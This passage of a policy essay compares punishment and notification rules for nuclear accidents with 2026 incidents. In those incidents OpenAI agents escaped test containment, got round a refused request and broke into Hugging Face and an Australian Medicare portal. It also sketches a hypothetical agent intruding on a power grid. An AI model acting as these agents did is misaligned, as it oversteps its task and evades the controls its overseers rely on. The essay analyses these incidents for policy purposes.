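Any rule for punishing accidents that the United States announced would also have applied to its own accidents. The country had many nuclear accidents, and its airborne alert put armed bombers over or near foreign territory every day, so American officials could reasonably expect that it would sometimes face punishment itself. Soviet officials knew more about their own accidents than anyone else did and may have made the same calculation. No strategist seems to have given this reason at the time, so it too is a reconstruction, though a plausible one.

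The objection is less damaging than it sounds, since drivers accept liability rules even though any of them might cause a crash. Suppose two countries each have a 1% yearly risk of an accident that harms the other, and whichever causes an accident must pay the other 100 in compensation. On average, each pays 1 and receives 1 a year, so neither is worse off. But either country would save 0.5 a year by halving its own risk, so both have more reason to be careful.

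Compensation works because it moves money from one country to the other. If the penalty is a bombed air base, both countries suffer losses and neither gains. Compensation also works best between countries with similar risks. A government that kept more weapons on alert, or kept them closer to its rival, would expect to pay more than it received and would probably refuse to sign an agreement.

### Where a penalty can work

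Punishment works best against choices that a government makes knowingly and that others can see before anything goes wrong, such as flying armed bombers over a neighbor or testing missiles without notice. A rival can object to the practice, impose a penalty and lift it when the practice stops. The government knows exactly how to avoid that penalty, but it has no sure way to avoid being punished for an accident that may happen despite all reasonable care.

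A penalty also gives a government more reason to prevent accidents when most of the harm would fall on other people, as in the bottom row of the table. Compensation suits this case well because it makes the government count losses that it would otherwise leave to its neighbors, and it does not have to frighten the government to do so.

After an accident, threats are useful for influencing what the rival government does next. A government can warn its rival not to fire a second missile, exploit the confusion or refuse to help make a lost weapon safe. It can also make clear that lying about the event will have worse consequences than admitting it. The rival still has something to gain by behaving well, provided that the first government has not already committed itself to punishing the accident as if it were an attack.

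## Threats to punish accidents and negligence that were made or proposed

President Kennedy came close to explicitly threatening retaliation for an accidental or unauthorized launch, a threat that strategists mostly did not address. In his televised speech of 22 October 1962, early in the Cuban missile crisis, he said the United States would treat "any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any nation in the Western Hemisphere" as a Soviet attack on the United States, requiring full retaliation against the Soviet Union. The passage, reprinted in Teaching American History's *Speech Announcing the Quarantine Against Cuba*, makes no exception for a missile that a Soviet officer fires without orders.

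### Missiles in Cuba

Read literally, this was a strict-liability threat, though Kennedy may not have had rogue officers in mind. The missiles were on an ally's territory, so Moscow might have hoped to blame a launch on Fidel Castro. Kennedy's sentence ruled out that excuse, and its wording was broad enough to rule out a claim of accident as well.

The Soviet Union could not have fitted locks to its missiles in Cuba within a few days, but Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, could keep the warheads in storage away from the launchers and tighten the orders of General Issa Pliyev, who commanded the Soviet forces there. According to Anatoly Gribkov, a general who helped plan the deployment, Khrushchev had given Pliyev permission that summer to use short-range nuclear rockets against an American landing if Pliyev lost contact with Moscow. The defense ministry drafted a written version of this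 permission in September, but the minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed it.

Soviet telegrams made public after the Cold War show that Moscow tightened its control before it knew what Kennedy would say. On the evening of 22 October, while Soviet leaders were waiting for his speech, Malinovsky ordered Pliyev to prepare to repel an invasion with all his forces except the nuclear ones. The speech can't explain that order. On 27 October, Malinovsky repeated the ban and specified that it covered the short-range weapons too. The threat may have contributed to the second order, but by then Moscow had other worries, including the risk of an imminent American attack.

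Khrushchev also began to insist that he had the weapons under control. On 24 October he told William Knox, an American businessman visiting Moscow, that the weapons would be fired only on his personal order. Three days later he wrote to Kennedy that Soviet officers held them, so there could be no accidental use. These assurances are probably the best evidence that the threat had some effect, although a leader trying to calm a crisis might have given them anyway.

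Kennedy's speech could have mattered more than the penalties in the earlier table, which gave a state with a great deal to lose little extra reason for care. Kennedy was removing doubt about who would suffer, which can matter even when the possible loss is already enormous. Suppose Khrushchev had thought there was a 60% chance that Washington would retaliate against the Soviet Union for a rogue launch, and the speech raised his estimate to 90%. Every precaution against such a launch would then have been worth 50% more to him.

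But the wording did not clearly cover Pliyev's Luna rockets, the weapons that Moscow controlled least firmly. Their range was too short to reach another country, and it is doubtful that firing one at American marines on a Cuban beach would have counted as an attack on a "nation in the Western Hemisphere". Kennedy did not know that nuclear warheads for the Lunas were in Cuba.

Neither leader retaliated when unauthorized acts and accidents happened. On 27 October, two Soviet generals in Cuba who could not reach Pliyev ordered a missile crew to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the pilot died. Kennedy's advisers had agreed four days earlier that the United States should attack the missile battery responsible if this happened, but Kennedy held off. Malinovsky told the command in Cuba that it had been too hasty. On the same day, another U-2, sent to collect air samples near the North Pole,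 got lost and flew over the Soviet Far East. Sagan recounts in *The Limits of Safety* that the American fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear air-to-air missiles. Khrushchev complained that his forces could have mistaken the plane for a bomber, but he took no further action.

A nuclear explosion in Florida would have been far harder to forgive than the loss of one aircraft. Still, anyone watching that day could have concluded that both leaders would look for a reason not to carry out a threat if they suspected the other had not ordered the act.

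### The note at the concert

In 1970, Moscow suggested that the two superpowers punish other countries together. Gerard Smith led the American delegation at that year's arms talks in Vienna, and Vladimir Semenov the Soviet one. According to a telegram summarized in a footnote to Smith (1970), *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, Semenov raised accidental launches, unauthorized launches and "provocative attack by a third party" as a single subject in April. His only concrete example was a geographic limit on patrols by missile submarines. Presumably he proposed it because a missile from the open sea could come from anyone, and keeping the superpowers' own submarines out of certain waters would make a third country's attack easier to recognize.

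Washington was wary from the start and had Smith's reply of 12 May redrafted to avoid any "implication of possible establishment of joint systems" for dealing with accidental or unauthorized launches, according to a government study published by the National Security Archive.

Semenov later handed Smith a note at a concert. Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, writes in his memoir *White House Years* that the note proposed that the two governments act together to stop any provocative attack that either learned a third country was planning. If they were too late, they would retaliate together against the guilty country. Smith also describes the approach in *Doubletalk*, his memoir of the talks.

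The likely target was China. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in March 1969, and documents published by the National Security Archive show that the CIA concluded Beijing had started the clash. That summer, a KGB officer in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear facilities. Nixon was meanwhile looking for a way to open relations with Beijing.

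On 9 July 1970, Kissinger told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the note "seemed almost to suggest a form of alliance". Kissinger's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that he expected no great trouble with the technical side of accidental war, meaning notification. On the political side, he said the cooperation Moscow wanted would significantly change the postwar international order. Dobrynin replied that the delegation in Vienna had written the clause, that he had had doubts about it himself, and that Moscow would drop it, though he said the important thing for his government was an agreement on provocative attack.

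American officials had other reasons to be careful. Kissinger did not want to split up the arms talks because he feared that Moscow would take the parts it liked and leave its offensive missiles unlimited. In the same conversation, he said that such a political matter belonged at a higher level, and he used it to press for a summit. Nixon was also thinking about China. According to the source notes in the State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*, he wrote "very significant! China" on Kissinger's covering memo to the record of a June conversation with Dobrynin. The comment was next to Kissinger's statement that a limited agreement, as Moscow defined it, would restrict missile defenses to protection against attacks by third countries.

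By 20 July, Kissinger was prepared to explore a narrower agreement. According to *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XII*, the State Department's published record, he offered to separate matters that concerned only the two countries, such as unauthorized missile launches and mass flights of bombers, from those that affected others. He wanted to negotiate this with Dobrynin himself, without Smith. The following year's Accidents Measures Agreement kept roughly to those limits.

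In these conversations, Kissinger's objections concerned China, the balance of power and the rest of the arms talks. He never argued that punishing a provocation would fail to deter it. Because Washington had strong political reasons to refuse the only known proposal for joint punishment, the lack of penalties in the 1971 agreement is weaker evidence of a considered theory about accidents than it might seem.

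The proposal is also not good evidence that accidents can be deterred. It was aimed at a government that deliberately tried to start a war between two others, a decision that a threat could influence. The proposal would have been hard to apply if a missile appeared and nobody could tell whether its owner had meant to fire it. If a Chinese missile had gone astray toward Siberia, Soviet leaders would have had every reason to call it a provocation and ask for American help in punishing China. The same rule might also have covered accidents by Britain and France, which were American allies with nuclear weapons.

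A weaker version of the idea survived in the 1973 Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to consult each other urgently if relations between them, or between either of them and another country, seemed to risk nuclear war, but they did not promise to punish anyone.

### Negligent governments and stolen bombs

After the attacks of September 2001, American officials worried that terrorists might steal or buy a nuclear weapon. People who are willing to die and have no capital city to lose are hard to deter. But they could not easily make bomb material themselves, and the governments that held it had something to lose.

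Anders Corr's "negligence doctrine" of 2005 would threaten governments with punishment if terrorists used nuclear material that those governments had secured badly. Robert Gallucci, who had negotiated with North Korea for the Clinton administration, made a related proposal in *Averting Nuclear Catastrophe* (2006). His "expanded deterrence" would threaten retaliation against states that leaked nuclear weapons or material by mistake as well as states that handed them over on purpose.

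The basic idea behind the proposals was sensible. Officials decide how many guards to hire and whether to keep accurate inventories before any theft occurs, so the threat of a penalty could influence those decisions. The threat could matter a lot if a stolen bomb is likely to explode abroad, because the government's own loss may then be small.

In the week of North Korea's first nuclear test, on 9 October 2006, Charles Krauthammer adapted Kennedy's sentence in a Washington Post column. In his version, the United States would regard any nuclear explosion on its own or its allies' territory as a North Korean attack. He wanted a threat that didn't depend on tracing the bomb. But under this rule the United States would have punished North Korea even for a bomb stolen in Russia, regardless of North Korea's own conduct. The regime would still have had a reason not to sell its bombs, since each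 sale would have increased its chance of being blamed for an explosion. Any other enemy of the United States, however, could have carried out a nuclear attack and had North Korea punished for it.

The government's own statements were narrower. On the day of the test, President George W. Bush said the United States would hold North Korea "fully accountable" if it transferred nuclear weapons or material. In February 2008 his national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, extended the warning to any state that supported or enabled terrorist efforts to obtain or use weapons of mass destruction, for example by facilitating or financing those efforts or by providing expertise or safe haven. The Obama administration repeated Hadley's warning almost word for word in 2010.

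"Enabling" could be stretched to include guarding a warehouse badly, but all of Hadley's examples are things a government would normally do knowingly. "Accountable" might mean anything from a lawsuit to an invasion. Officials never publicly committed the United States to bomb a country for poor security. In a 2008 study, Levi argued against relying on Cold War threats to make governments guard their stockpiles, and explained why such a commitment would have been unwise.

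One problem with threatening to punish negligence was credibility. Russia had the most nuclear material that could go missing, but it could destroy the United States, so a threat to attack it over a careless guard would have been hard to believe. A threat against Pakistan would also have been hard to believe, because Pakistan was an American partner with its own nuclear weapons. North Korea was easier to threaten, but the main worry there was a deliberate sale rather than negligence.

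Levi's more serious objection was that a government threatened with retaliation might not ask for help when it needed it most. Suppose officials discover that enough material for a bomb is missing. If they say nothing, there is a 20% chance that terrorists will explode a bomb made from it in an American city. If they raise the alarm at once, foreign police and intelligence services join the search and the chance falls to 5%. Let the loss from American retaliation be 1,000, and suppose that investigators could trace an unreported bomb to its source half the time.

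If the government stays silent, its expected loss is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 1,000, or 100. If it reports the theft, everyone knows where the material came from, so its expected loss from retaliation is 0.05 × 1,000, or 50, plus the loss from sanctions and embarrassment. The government reports the theft if that additional loss is less than 50. The threat has helped, because it gives the government a strong interest in getting the material back.

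If investigators could trace only one bomb in five, though, the government's expected loss from silence would be just 40. It would keep quiet even if the admission itself did it no harm, and the chance of an explosion would stay at 20%. A bigger threat would not help. With retaliation at 2,000, the expected loss would be 80 from silence and at least 100 from reporting.

The result changes if Washington promises to spare any government that reports a theft promptly. A government that reports then faces only sanctions and embarrassment. With retaliation set at 1,000 and the poorer tracing, it will report as long as the combined harm from sanctions and embarrassment is less than 40. Levi's objection is therefore very strong against a rule that punishes every leak, but weaker against one that punishes concealment. However, an exemption reduces the pressure to pay for guards in advance, and it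 works only if the government trusts Washington to keep its promise after a city has been destroyed.

In April 2004, United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 instead required every state to secure materials that could be used in weapons of mass destruction, and invited states with the means to help others to offer that help. It set no penalty for a theft. Like the 1971 agreement, it made precautions a duty and left governments some reason to admit that theirs were inadequate, although a determined government could comply formally while changing very little.

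### A city as proof

A government that expects to be punished for an attack may have to prove that the attack was an accident. The novel *Fail-Safe*, by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, describes an extreme case. A technical fault sends a group of American bombers the order to attack Moscow. The crews have been trained to ignore voices on the radio after they receive their orders, because an enemy could imitate the president. The president telephones Khrushchev, and American officers tell the Soviet air defenses how to shoot the bombers down, but at least one gets through. To persuade Khrushchev not to retaliate, the president has an American bomber destroy New York.

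Almost no attacker would destroy his own largest city to support a lie, so the sacrifice is much stronger evidence than a message. Suppose Khrushchev at first sees an even chance that the attack is deliberate. If an honest president would sacrifice New York one time in five and an attacker one time in a thousand, the sacrifice cuts the chance of a deliberate attack to about 0.5%.

In *Fail-Safe*, the American president's help with the Soviet air defenses removes most of the doubt about whether the attack was an accident before he has New York bombed. Suppose the Soviets initially see a 50% chance that the attack is deliberate. If an honest president would offer such help nine times in ten and an attacker one time in twenty, the offer cuts that chance to about 5%. The offer is convincing because it would ruin a real attack, while the destruction of New York is convincing only because it is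 terrible. The help might also have saved Moscow.

In the book, the sacrifice of New York also serves as retribution. Khrushchev largely believes the president, but he has lost his capital, and his country and army may demand revenge even for an accident. Retribution is a separate task from proving what happened, though a government would probably face both at once after a real accident. Compensation might be enough if an accident damaged a few houses, but nobody knows what would be enough after the loss of a city.

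Burdick and Wheeler also include a reason to doubt the president's good faith. One of his advisers, Professor Groeteschele, wants to follow the accident with a full attack because he expects the Soviet leaders to surrender. A Soviet general who guessed that someone in Washington was arguing for this would be right. Even if Moscow learned that the first bombers flew by mistake, it would still not know what the United States had decided to do next, which is the more urgent question.

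If superpowers adopted the president's bargain as a rule, each would have a powerful reason to prevent accidents. The bargain might prevent all-out war once, if it came as a surprise, but it would be useless as a policy. Few governments would believe beforehand that a president would keep it, and a leader willing to lose one of his own cities to destroy his enemy's capital might start a war on those terms.

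### Using the danger

All these threats assume that governments want to reduce the risk of losing control. Schelling pointed out that they could also use that risk to make threats. In his 1959 essay *The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance*, later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, he considered how a country could credibly threaten a war that would destroy it too. Nobody believes a man in a rowing boat who says he will drown himself and his companion unless the companion rows. But if he starts rocking the boat, it may tip over even if he doesn't want it to, so the companion has a reason to row.

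Schelling described brinkmanship as the deliberate creation of "a recognizable risk of war, a risk that one does not completely control". The threatener only has to decide to let the danger continue and never has to decide on war itself.

An invented example shows why this can work when an ordinary threat does not. Suppose nuclear war would mean a loss of 1,000 for each of two countries. In a dispute between them, the first would gain 50 by getting its way, and the second would lose 20 by giving in. The first country can't credibly threaten certain war over something worth 50, but it might accept a risk of war of up to 5%, since 5% of 1,000 is 50. The second should give in once the risk passes 2%. The first country can therefore credibly threaten a crisis that carries a 3% risk of war, and the second should give in to that threat.

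Perfect control would remove this threat. If locks, hotlines and calm officers cut the danger in such a crisis to 0.1%, the second country could wait out the crisis. It would give in only if the first country openly decided to start a war, and it would know that the first had no reason to.

Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that the blockade of Cuba worked partly by creating a risk of unintended escalation. Stopping Soviet ships did not directly harm the missile sites, but it meant that a captain like Savitsky, whose submarine American destroyers forced to the surface, might do something neither government wanted. The danger helped persuade Khrushchev to withdraw the missiles, and it also frightened Kennedy, who made concessions of his own.

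In October 1969, Nixon used the danger more deliberately by secretly raising the readiness of American nuclear forces. He hoped that Moscow would notice, fear that he was losing his restraint over Vietnam, and press Hanoi to make peace. Late that month, SAC flew nuclear-armed B-52s over the Arctic, less than two years after the crash at Thule had ended its regular airborne alert. In *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003), Sagan and the historian Jeremi Suri found that the commanders carrying out the operation did not know its purpose, and that some of their activities were dangerous. Moscow did not deliver a settlement in Vietnam. Soviet leaders could easily have connected the alert with their tense confrontation with China at the time.

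A government that repeatedly gets its way by putting both sides in danger faces a risk of war that accumulates over many crises. Suppose a crisis arises every five years and each actually carries a 3% risk of war. Over forty years, the chance of at least one war is 1 − 0.97⁸, or about 22%. Leaders may find the risk reasonable in each crisis, but few would have accepted the combined risk.

Schelling's argument gives governments a reason to keep some uncertainty in a crisis. Kissinger's position in 1975 fits it fairly well, since he wanted to leave Moscow unsure about launch on warning because of the effect on Soviet planners. The argument gives no reason to keep faulty switches or unlocked weapons in peacetime, because a danger can frighten a rival only if the rival knows about it, and the weaknesses that worried Sandia's engineers were mostly secret. Officers who resisted locks and safety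 devices talked about reliability in wartime and the honor of their service. There is little sign that they wanted accidents to remain possible in order to worry Moscow.

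## Which of these reasons hold for AI crossings that no government chose

An AI agent is a program that carries out long tasks on a computer, choosing its own steps. In June and July 2026, agents run by OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, broke into computers that nobody had told them to attack. One reached non-public files behind an Australian government website. Others got into Hugging Face, an American company whose site AI developers use to store and share code. Neither incident was strictly an AI crossing, because states had not declared an international limit on this kind of intrusion by AI, but both were close enough to show which of the nuclear reasons still apply.

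### Hugging Face

People at OpenAI decided to run cybersecurity tests on models with reduced safeguards, without intending to attack anyone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and compromised Hugging Face's systems and some of OpenAI's own research systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI maintains in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that its production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If that is right, the company already had a tool that could have alerted its staff.

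Hugging Face had begun to respond before OpenAI knew it had caused the break-in. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials and learned that they no longer worked. This was about a week after the break-in, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June*. Both companies are American, so no foreign government had to decide how to respond.

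### The Medicare portal

The Australian case did involve a foreign government. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, running without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament in November to reconstruct what followed.

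OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew about it. The company attributed the delay after it knew to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

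The email went to an address for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. On 15 September they confirmed the weakness, took the portal offline and rated the incident "low" in impact. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard about it on 19 September. Nobody in Australia had detected the break-in. The agent had seen aggregate health statistics and file names but, as far as investigators could tell, no patient records.

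The Australian government directed its response at OpenAI. Albanese called Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and ordered an inquiry that would consider criminal charges (KBIA, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke*, 2026). OpenAI apologized in writing on 29 September and again at a parliamentary hearing the following week. On 10 November the government announced plans for a regulator that could impose large penalties on AI companies, including for failing to report incidents quickly. It also accepted a review's recommendation to consider a "failure to prevent" offence (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). This offence would apply to a company whose model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent.

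News reports describe no protest to Washington, no demand for compensation from the American government and no threats between states, though a private approach might not have been reported. Albanese raised the subject at the United Nations. On 21 September, two days after his office learned of the breach, Australia joined more than 20 countries in calling for control of the most advanced AI models. FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* reports that President Donald Trump used his own speech there to attack calls to slow AI down.

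### Nobody in government decided

The basic reason for not relying on punishment also applies here. No American official chose to enter the Medicare portal, so there was no decision for a threat against the United States to change. Such a threat could not have influenced the agent either, because the agent was pursuing an answer about medical spending and had no stake in American trade or security. When the portal refused its requests, the agent found another way in. OpenAI can train an agent to stop when it is refused, but that training is a safeguard, like a lock on a weapon, rather than a threat of punishment.

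OpenAI had earlier chosen to run the agent without its usual safeguards, and had decided how closely to watch it. Tony Burke, the Australian minister for cybersecurity, said no one should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". His comparison with a gun fits well, because a gun owner can be careless without meaning to shoot anybody.

But the government had less direct control over these decisions than over the corresponding nuclear ones. A president who wanted safer bombs could order the Air Force to install better switches, even if the Air Force took years to do it, whereas making AI tests safer requires the president to persuade companies or get a law passed. A threat against the United States would therefore have to influence the president, then Congress or a regulator, and finally the managers who set up the test.

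### Where the harm falls

Nuclear powers had strong reasons to prevent accidents even without any outside penalty, because their own people and bases were usually closest to the accident. This is less true of AI. The Medicare break-in did almost no direct harm to the United States, while Australia had to close a public service and search its systems.

Where the harm occurs depends partly on the task. OpenAI's models were trying to answer questions about Australia, so they went to Australian websites. A company that tests its agents on questions about every country spreads the risk across all of them. Its own government bears only part of the harm, so it has less reason to pay for precautions, like the state with little to lose in the earlier calculation about care.

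The harm sometimes falls on the United States itself, however. FBC News also reports that AI agents got into American government sites, including those of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. The American government therefore has its own reasons to want better control. So does OpenAI, which hopes to build large data centers in Australia and is already involved in one outside Sydney, according to The Standard's *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. It sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to Australia to apologize.

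These losses make OpenAI more careful only in countries where it has business to protect. A small country with a negligible market could suffer the same break-in and get only an email to the same generic address, with no visit afterward.

### Penalties too small to start a war

A nuclear power whose missile had gone astray might have launched the rest of its missiles if it expected severe punishment. The Medicare hack carried no such risk. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". A proportionate penalty might be a fine or a delay in approving a data center, and neither would make American leaders fear an attack.

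The biggest difference between the two kinds of accident so far is that AI incidents vary in severity, while even one accidental nuclear explosion would have been a catastrophe. Governments can therefore try out modest penalties on AI incidents that do modest harm.

But the difference comes from the harm done so far, and an agent that can enter a statistics portal might enter something more dangerous. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes proposals in which Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai consider AI systems that interfere with nuclear command networks. The government under attack might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the interference. The old objection would then apply in full, because a promise to punish accidents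 would make both governments more afraid.

The nuclear powers also had accidents of their own, which gave them a reason not to set a rule that might be used against them. Australia, by contrast, has no company comparable to OpenAI, so it could support strict penalties without expecting to pay many of them. The United States would expect to pay penalties far more often than it collected them, so the two countries would struggle to agree on such a rule. The United States and China both have leading AI companies, so payments between them might be closer to even.

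### Companies instead of armed forces

A foreign government can regulate OpenAI, at least where the company wants to do business, but it could not penalize the Strategic Air Command. Deccan Chronicle's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026) reports that Australia's planned standards would cover every leading AI company that wants to operate there. A penalty on the company targets the people who decide how to isolate and monitor a test, and it leaves the American government out of the dispute.

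Even this causes diplomatic friction. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) notes that Washington had already criticized Australia for barring young children and teenagers from social media, a ban that affected American companies. A penalty on the United States itself would presumably meet much stronger resistance.

Companies have also been more open than nuclear commands, though within limits. Military records were decades old before Sagan could study them, while two independent research firms, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face attack about six weeks after it happened. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains that OpenAI requested the analysis and limited it to events between 7 and 13 July. The warning signs that OpenAI missed had appeared weeks before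 that period, so the investigators studied the attack more than the management that had allowed it.

This advantage depends on who runs the agent. If an army or intelligence service loses control of one, its government will probably keep the records secret, and foreign regulators will have no license to withdraw. That situation would be much more like the one Sagan described in nuclear commands.

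### Incidents that repeat

No nuclear weapon has exploded by accident, so nobody can measure how much a new lock or rule reduced the number of explosions. Albanese has spoken of dozens of cases in which AI agents wrongly gained access to information. If there were 40 such cases in a year and a new rule halved the underlying rate, the next year would bring about 20. Had the rate stayed at 40, chance alone would rarely produce fewer than 28 cases, so regulators would have good evidence that something had improved.

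They would also have to know how many agents were running. If companies ran twice as many the next year, another 40 break-ins would mean that each agent had become half as likely to cause one. More thorough searches could also raise the count without any increase in break-ins, since the Medicare case came to light only when OpenAI went through its old records.

A second break-in was a small test of whether OpenAI had learned from Medicare. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said at the hearing on 6 October that the company now monitored models in real time during training and had notified the New South Wales government of the break-in within 48 hours. That is much faster than the 83 days it took to report the Medicare break-in. But one prompt report under pressure from an angry parliament is weak evidence of lasting change, and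 the second break-in shows that containment was still inadequate.

Lessons about AI may also not last as long as lessons about nuclear weapons did. A strong link that works on one bomb will work on an identical bomb twenty years later. But Walayat Hussain, an AI researcher at the Australian Catholic University, told The Straits Times in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* that agents improve every few months, so we learn very little from last year's test. A test environment that contained one model may not contain its successor.

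### Malfunction or instruction

An accident is probably harder to tell from an attack with AI than with nuclear weapons. A lone missile is unlikely to be the start of a nuclear war, but an agent that escapes from a test may leave much the same traces as one sent by an intelligence service.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government initially sees a 30% chance that its rival acted deliberately. If it detects a single missile, which it would expect in 95% of accidents but only 1% of attacks, its estimate falls below 1%. If it instead finds an AI agent in its network, using a method it would expect in 80% of malfunctions and 60% of ordered operations, its estimate falls only to 24%.

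The best evidence is in the developer's records, which can show what task people gave the agent and what it did next. These records often contain more than anyone could recover from a crashed bomber, but the victim doesn't have them. Officials in Canberra were not confident they knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September, twelve days after its email. When Marles said afterward that the agent "wasn't asked to" break in, he was relying largely on information from the company that had run it.

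Australia had little reason to doubt this account, because the United States is its ally and the data had no obvious military use. China would find the same assurance much harder to accept from an American company, and the United States would be just as suspicious of a Chinese one.

### A case for punishing the state

It is hard to find a full published argument for punishing a state over an AI incident it did not order. The Australian proposals concern companies, but they suggest how such an argument could be made.

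An Australian fine could matter to OpenAI, which wants customers and data centers in Australia, but a company with no business there could ignore it. The company's home government could still make it isolate, report on or stop its tests. But if most of the harm would fall abroad, that government might not act, particularly if it saw AI as a race. The threat of losing trade or paying compensation would give it a reason to act.

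The threat would also remove an excuse. If states never faced consequences for malfunctions, an intelligence service could run its operations through a commercial agent and blame the company when someone noticed. A state that faced consequences either way would gain less from doing this.

The proposed Australian offence would make the argument more reasonable, because it punishes a company only if it failed to take reasonable steps. A similar rule for states would spare a government that had required good safeguards and was still unlucky. This is fairer than strict liability and gives the government a clear way to avoid the penalty. But a foreign accuser would have to judge those safeguards without being able to inspect the laboratories. It would also be judging a rival while its own public was angry.

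Levi's objection about stolen nuclear material applies here, since a government that fears punishment may hide a problem when it most needs help. The objection may be even stronger for AI because, unlike a warhead missing from a bunker, an AI break-in may go unnoticed unless someone checks the records.

### A case for notification without blame

Australia's whole response to the Medicare break-in began with OpenAI's email, which described the weakness the agent had used. The government had missed the break-in for nearly three months and might never have found it on its own. A company that expected heavy punishment could have searched its old test runs less thoroughly, or deleted them.

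Secrecy is already a problem even without such a penalty. Reuters reported that OpenAI disclosed some incidents late because it discovered them late, and chose not to disclose others at all. So besides a promise not to punish, companies and governments need a clear duty to report, with a penalty for staying silent.

Jiang proposes a military hotline between the United States and China so that either government could tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. The last category matters most because it would let a government send its first message before it had a complete explanation, as with "unexplained" incidents under the Accidents Measures Agreement. The proposal does not require the victim to forgive anything, but the message would be most useful if the sender did not expect it to be treated as a confession.

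Kwon came to a similar view. He told the Australian parliament that it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. He also supported mandatory reporting. He had an interest in doing so, because it would suit OpenAI better than criminal liability, but he was also describing a mistake his company had just made.

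Hussain wants companies to notify the government within 72 hours when their models enter its systems without permission. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare break-in by 12 August, so a deadline counted from that record would have required it to notify the government by 15 August, 26 days before it did. If the 72 hours had started at the break-in itself, OpenAI would have missed the deadline because it had not yet discovered the break-in. A reporting rule therefore also has to require companies to check whether their models have broken into government systems.

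The new offence may undermine Australia's proposed reporting rule. Besides options for the offence, the review recommended that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). If Australia adopted both, a company that reported promptly could be giving prosecutors the evidence against it. Parliament could avoid this by limiting how prosecutors may use such reports, or by treating a prompt report as partial proof that the company took reasonable steps.

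Somebody also has to receive the message. Services Australia told its technicians about the break-in long before it told the prime minister, and the AI Safety Institute, the government's AI testing body, heard only after nine days. Governments can also have their own reasons to keep an incident quiet. While ministers were still learning the facts, Services Australia's head of security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

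### An agent in the power grid

The two policies are easier to compare in a more dangerous case. Suppose country B has declared its power grid off limits to AI systems. A company in rival country A asks an agent to forecast winter electricity demand. The grid's computers block the agent's request for live data, so it breaks in. It then writes a small test file to see whether it has control, as OpenAI's agent did on the Medicare server. The file trips a safety system on the old equipment, and two million people lose power on a January evening because of a test that nobody in A's government knew about.

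Under the first policy, B has announced that it will hold A responsible for any such attack and retaliate in kind. A year earlier, that threat might have led A's government to order companies to keep their test agents off the open internet, which would have prevented the power outage.

But the order did not work, or A never gave it. B's engineers find an intruder using rented servers in a third country and trace it to A by midnight. The company has not noticed anything, much as OpenAI took about a week to learn what its agents had done to Hugging Face. B retaliates before dawn by shutting down part of A's grid. A's leaders know they ordered nothing and have never heard of the test, so the attack looks unprovoked to them, and they have to decide how to respond.

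If the company discovers the problem during the evening, it has to tell a government that will suffer for admitting it. Officials may well ask for more evidence before they call B. Meanwhile, the agent may still be inside the grid, so B's engineers could restore the power and lose it again.

Under the second policy, both countries have agreed to report such incidents at once, and B has promised not to treat a prompt report as an admission of hostile intent. The company stops the agent and tells its government, which sends B the servers' addresses and the method of entry. This report is more useful than a message about a missile that has already landed, because it helps B end the attack and repair the damage. B keeps its forces where they are while its engineers check the information.

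The promise of no blame also has drawbacks. A year earlier, A's government would have noticed that it had less to fear from a blackout in B, and so it may have let the company test its agents however it liked. And if people in B have died in the cold, B's government will find it very hard to say that nobody owes them anything.

B still has to decide whether to believe the message. Suppose B initially thinks there is a 40% chance that A ordered the attack. If the blackout was an accident, A opens the company's records to inspectors 90% of the time under the second policy, but only 30% of the time under the first, where admitting the accident brings retaliation. If A ordered the attack, it opens the records 10% of the time under either policy, perhaps after forging them. B's suspicion would then change as follows.

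| Policy | A opens the records | A refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation even for accidents | 18% | 46% |
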